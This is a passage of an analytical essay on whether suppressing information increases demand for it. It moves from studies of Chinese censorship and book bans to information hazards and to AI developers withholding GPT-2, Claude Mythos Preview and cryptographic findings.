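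The result conflicts more with Cialdini's "almost invariably" than with reactance theory. Most of these students had probably never regularly read foreign news, so the controls had not taken away a freedom they were used to exercising. The result also conflicts with the expectation that a ban creates demand by itself. Yang similarly said in a summary from the American Economic Association that researchers had treated censorship as a matter of supply and now had to think about demand as well.

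Of these studies of real bans, only the Beijing experiment measured beliefs about the censored subjects. Students became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government after reading the uncensored news. But none of the studies tested whether people come to believe banned information that they have not received.

Some evidence suggests that censorship can also work over much longer periods. Caesmann and colleagues cite research that found the Catholic Church's censorship during the Counter-Reformation limited the spread of Protestant writing. It also did a great deal of damage by holding back the spread of knowledge in general.

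### China's block on Instagram

The same internet controls had a very different effect when they took away something people already used. China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that the block disrupted the habits of millions of people and led many of them to learn how to evade it. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that by 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users reach blocked sites.

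Anyone who used a VPN to reach Instagram could also reach Twitter, Facebook and other sites that China had blocked for years. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, says in its summary of the study that the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Hobbs and Roberts found that people who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests and to interact with Chinese activists. The block may have been meant to keep out news of the protests, but it gave some people their first access to that news.

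These people could have downloaded a VPN before the block, as the Open Technology Fund points out, but they did so only after losing Instagram. This fits reactance theory, but habit explains it equally well, since people who use an app every day to see friends' photographs have a good reason to want it back, whether or not they resent the censor. Either way, they were trying to get Instagram back and gained access to the political material in the process. Most of them had not been drawn to Twitter, even though it had been blocked for years.

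According to Lantern's summary, 53% of active Instagram users in China still reached the site after the block. Many people therefore evaded a powerful censor, but nearly half lost access. Hobbs and Roberts measured what people did online and whom they interacted with, so their data don't show whether the block changed anyone's beliefs.

### The bans nobody hears about

The Streisand effect is famous because of cases in which suppression failed, but these cases are a very misleading sample. Attempts that draw a large audience to the material get reported, but successful ones usually don't, because few people ever learn that the material existed. Suppose censors try to suppress 1,000 items, and 50 of these attempts backfire. If the public hears about all 50 but only 10 of the other 950, anyone judging by the known cases would think that suppression backfires 83% of the time (50 out of 60),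 when the true figure is 5%.

Nobody knows how large this distortion is, but the book bans give some idea of how large it could be. The 25 titles that gained readers also received the most news coverage, so a person who followed book bans only in the news would mostly hear about books that benefited. Even the full list of 468 banned titles is probably incomplete, since school districts do not usually announce their bans.

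Some censors try to avoid attention. In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Roberts said that internet users are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach can greatly change what they read. An obvious ban can draw people towards the material, but a user who gives up on a slow page may never suspect a censor, and so has no reason to feel defiant or to conclude that the page contained something important.

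The missing cases matter for predicting how often a ban will backfire, but less for Cialdini's claim, which is about people who know of the ban. The experimenters in the 1970s made sure their students knew. Some people must also have known about the bans on the 443 less prominent books, and they may have wanted those books more as a result. If so, they were too few to show up in the lending records of an entire state.

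## Withheld AI research and information-hazard policies

### When true information is the danger

AI developers who hold back a finding usually argue that it is an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb. Merely showing that something is possible can help others do it.

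Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which drawing attention to an idea adds risk even though the idea is already public. An adversary has to search many possible ways of doing harm for the most effective ones, and pointing out one of these shortens the search.

Cialdini worried that censorship might win support for weak positions. A developer who withholds a working attack on encryption worries instead that someone will want it enough to find it and use it. People who believe the attack works are right, so desire matters more than belief here, and who wants the attack matters a great deal.

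Bostrom wrote that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, partly because secrets are alluring and partly because an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is another famous failure, and most buyers were only curious. The adversary's inference is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on a psychological quirk.

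### Three ways to withhold a finding

A developer can keep quiet about a finding, announce it but withhold the details, or share it only with vetted users. The theories of the censorship effect make different predictions for each policy.

| Theory | Silent withholding | Announced withholding | Access for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | No effect, since nobody knows of a loss | Weak, unless people expected access | Stronger among people who apply and fail, or who lose access |
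| Commodity theory | No effect | More desire | More desire, since a few people have it |
| Publicity | No effect unless someone leaks it | More attention | More attention if the programme is public |
| Secrecy heuristic | No effect unless someone leaks it | People may overrate whatever leaks | Vetted users may overrate what they receive |
| The decision as evidence | No effect unless someone notices a gap | Depends on why people think the developer withheld it | The same, but vetted users can correct false impressions |

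Few people expect to read a company's unpublished research, so withholding it should provoke less reactance than when, for example, a security researcher's usual AI model starts refusing tasks it used to perform. The secrecy heuristic may affect professionals too. A commenter on *Scarcity* cited former CIA officer Michael Scheuer's claim that the agency's analysts often ignored public sources in favour of confidential ones. Balance theory hardly applies to a mathematical result, because people do not support or oppose it as they would a policy.

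Withholding research can also reveal information. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) notes that American physicists decided in 1940 to stop publishing papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the missing papers, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942. However, Flyorov noticed because a whole field had stopped publishing, and one company's unpublished result would be much less noticeable.

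### LessWrong and GPT-2

People who worry about AI have long been familiar with the idea that secrecy makes knowledge attractive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, followed his summary of Cialdini with *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (2008). He suggested, half-jokingly, that more people would study science if robed gurus guarded it in vaults, because people assume that freely available knowledge can't be important. He wasn't seriously proposing to make science secret, and he offered no new evidence. One commenter objected that the public values what is in the Bible even though copies are given away. Another pointed out that media studies departments could hide their knowledge too, which would leave science no better off.

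When LessWrong reran the post in 2012, a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* asked whether anyone had tried to establish how solid the idea was. Another replied that people should not confuse secrecy meant to hide ideas with secrecy meant to spread them. The distinction between intentions is useful, but secrecy meant to hide an idea can still spread it.

An earlier example comes from LessWrong, where a user called Roko suggested in July 2010 that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. If so, just reading the argument could put someone at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for about five years. The argument became famous as "Roko's basilisk", and accounts of it usually mentioned the ban.

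Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He said he removed it because it resembled a class of ideas that might harm readers and could not benefit anyone. He regretted not making clear that his angry reply to Roko did not mean he believed the argument. Many people had inferred from the ban that he did, but this doesn't show that the ban persuaded them of the argument itself. It is also hard to attribute the argument's fame to the ban alone, since a story about a vengeful AI might have spread anyway.

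Openly withholding an AI model became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own replication. The controversy may have encouraged them, but OpenAI had published a description of the model, and researchers often replicate models that nobody has withheld. Withholding a model whose design is public may therefore delay its replication by only a few months.

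### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. By October the company had opened a wider programme, with three levels of access for security professionals.

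Commentators disagreed about what the restriction meant. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought it sounded necessary. A sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. If people treat withholding as evidence, we should expect such disagreement, because a company might withhold a model for safety or for publicity. But a few commentators don't show how people in general reacted, and these commentators were also responding to Anthropic's detailed claims about the model.

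Two months later the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On a combination of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

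Epoch AI also explained why some sceptics had thought Mythos no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some published tests had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. People who relied on those tests underrated the withheld model, the opposite of what commodity theory would predict. Restricted access probably made the confusion harder to clear up, because few outsiders could try the stronger version.

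The announcement may also have created an attention hazard. Epoch AI found that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and the startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Anthropic may therefore have alerted attackers to what they could do with tools they already had, though it alerted defenders too.

None of this shows whether the restriction made people want Mythos more. The partners' heavy use is poor evidence that it did, because they had free credits and urgent flaws to fix. A better test would compare applications, searches and attempts at unauthorised access for Mythos with those for an equally capable model that anyone could use.

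### When an AI refuses to answer

Developers can also release a model but restrict part of what it does. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve its strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers. Ordinary users generally encounter such limits when a model refuses a request.

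In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 599 US adults reacted to refusals by an AI system. Participants saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and the AI appeared to answer each one correctly, answer it falsely or refuse. One group saw no refusals. The others saw two or four, either without an explanation or with the explanation that the AI had not found enough information or had found conflicting information.

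Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, explaining a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were more frequent, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Explanations did not change how people rated the AI system overall, though they were associated with a less negative view of AI refusals in general. Occasional refusals also didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

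Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether participants wanted the missing answers more or looked for them elsewhere. The refusals also did not suggest that the AI was withholding a dangerous answer. Refusals on ethical grounds are closer to censorship, and Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch in which users rated such refusals much lower than ordinary responses. But people can dislike a refusal without wanting the answer more.

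No experiment seems to have tested withheld AI research directly. Researchers could tell some participants that a developer had withheld a finding as dangerous, and tell a control group, which the 1975 experiment lacked, that the same finding was unavailable for a mundane reason. They could then measure how much each group wanted the details and how powerful they believed the finding to be.

### The cryptographic findings

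Anthropic has published attacks on cryptography when they did not threaten systems in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) announced that the companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and they saw no immediate threat to the public.

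Organisations are unlikely to hurry to replace their encryption unless someone tells them it is weak, so complete silence would have been harmful. The two companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. They had expected to take several more years.

The partial disclosures caused a lot of confusion. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes weeks of clues, including vague social media posts by employees. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security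 Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Bitcoin fell sharply that week and cybersecurity shares rose. Prices are better evidence of belief than press coverage, because traders risk their own money, but these changes don't show that secrecy made anyone overestimate the danger. The traders were responding to several official and corporate warnings about encryption, and might have reacted even more strongly if the companies had published everything.

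The joint statement also gave experts a clue about which cryptography was affected. The companies said that post-quantum standards were safe because they rest on different mathematics. That left few candidates, since the cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, had described the older public-key systems as based on elliptic curves and RSA. On 8 December EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, and that OpenAI had reproduced much of Anthropic's October result in November. Within three days, then, the press had reported the type of cryptography and the rough dates, but not the method.

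We could learn a lot from OpenAI's result if we knew how much OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's. If OpenAI had heard nothing, other teams with similar models may soon find the weakness even if no one announces it. If OpenAI had heard that the attack existed, its quick success may show how much that knowledge helps.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and fix them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument against slowing research still seems right,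 since a pause by two companies would not stop anyone else from looking for such discoveries. But it doesn't settle how much to disclose, and a developer who discloses too much could help the adversaries she has in mind.

### Whether withholding backfires

Extra interest in a withheld attack makes rediscovery more likely only if it comes from people who can do the mathematics. People who argue that withholding backfires often overlook this distinction. Suppose that 20 teams in the world could rediscover the attack, and that each team that tries has an independent 10% chance of succeeding within a year. If two teams are already trying, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. If an announcement brings that number to ten, the chance rises to 65%. If it also doubles each team's chance by revealing where to look, the chance rises to 89%.

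The figures are invented, but they show why a developer should worry more about what an announcement reveals to experts than about how many people it interests. Announcing a finding can be much more dangerous than staying silent, yet still safer than publishing the method, which would give it to all 20 teams at once. An announcement also gives defenders a reason to start work, so the danger depends largely on whether they can replace the vulnerable systems before someone rediscovers the attack.

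Widespread curiosity matters more for a withheld model than for a withheld proof, because someone with little skill might be able to use a model like Mythos if they got access. Each additional person who wants access is therefore a potential attacker. Public interest may fade within days, as it did with Kiwi Farms, but a capable rival only has to notice the announcement once. A trusted developer might reduce curiosity by promising to publish after a fix. The liked expert with the unfinished study had a similar effect in 1975, but only for a speech that students already opposed.

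If the public discovers that a developer kept quiet about a serious danger, it may not believe the developer's next warning. Outsiders also cannot check withheld results. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results, like the one on AES, may need experts to check that a proof establishes the right claim, even if a computer has verified it. The public cannot check the December findings in either way. OpenAI's work provides some confirmation, but OpenAI has similar reasons to impress the public.

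Vetted access allows more scrutiny. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model the institute had tested failed each time.

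In April, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of the details of many unpatched flaws, which made it partly accountable for them before it could describe them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to recover the text from the string. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the company had them in April. Until then, the public has to take Anthropic's word that the flaws are real and as serious as it claims.
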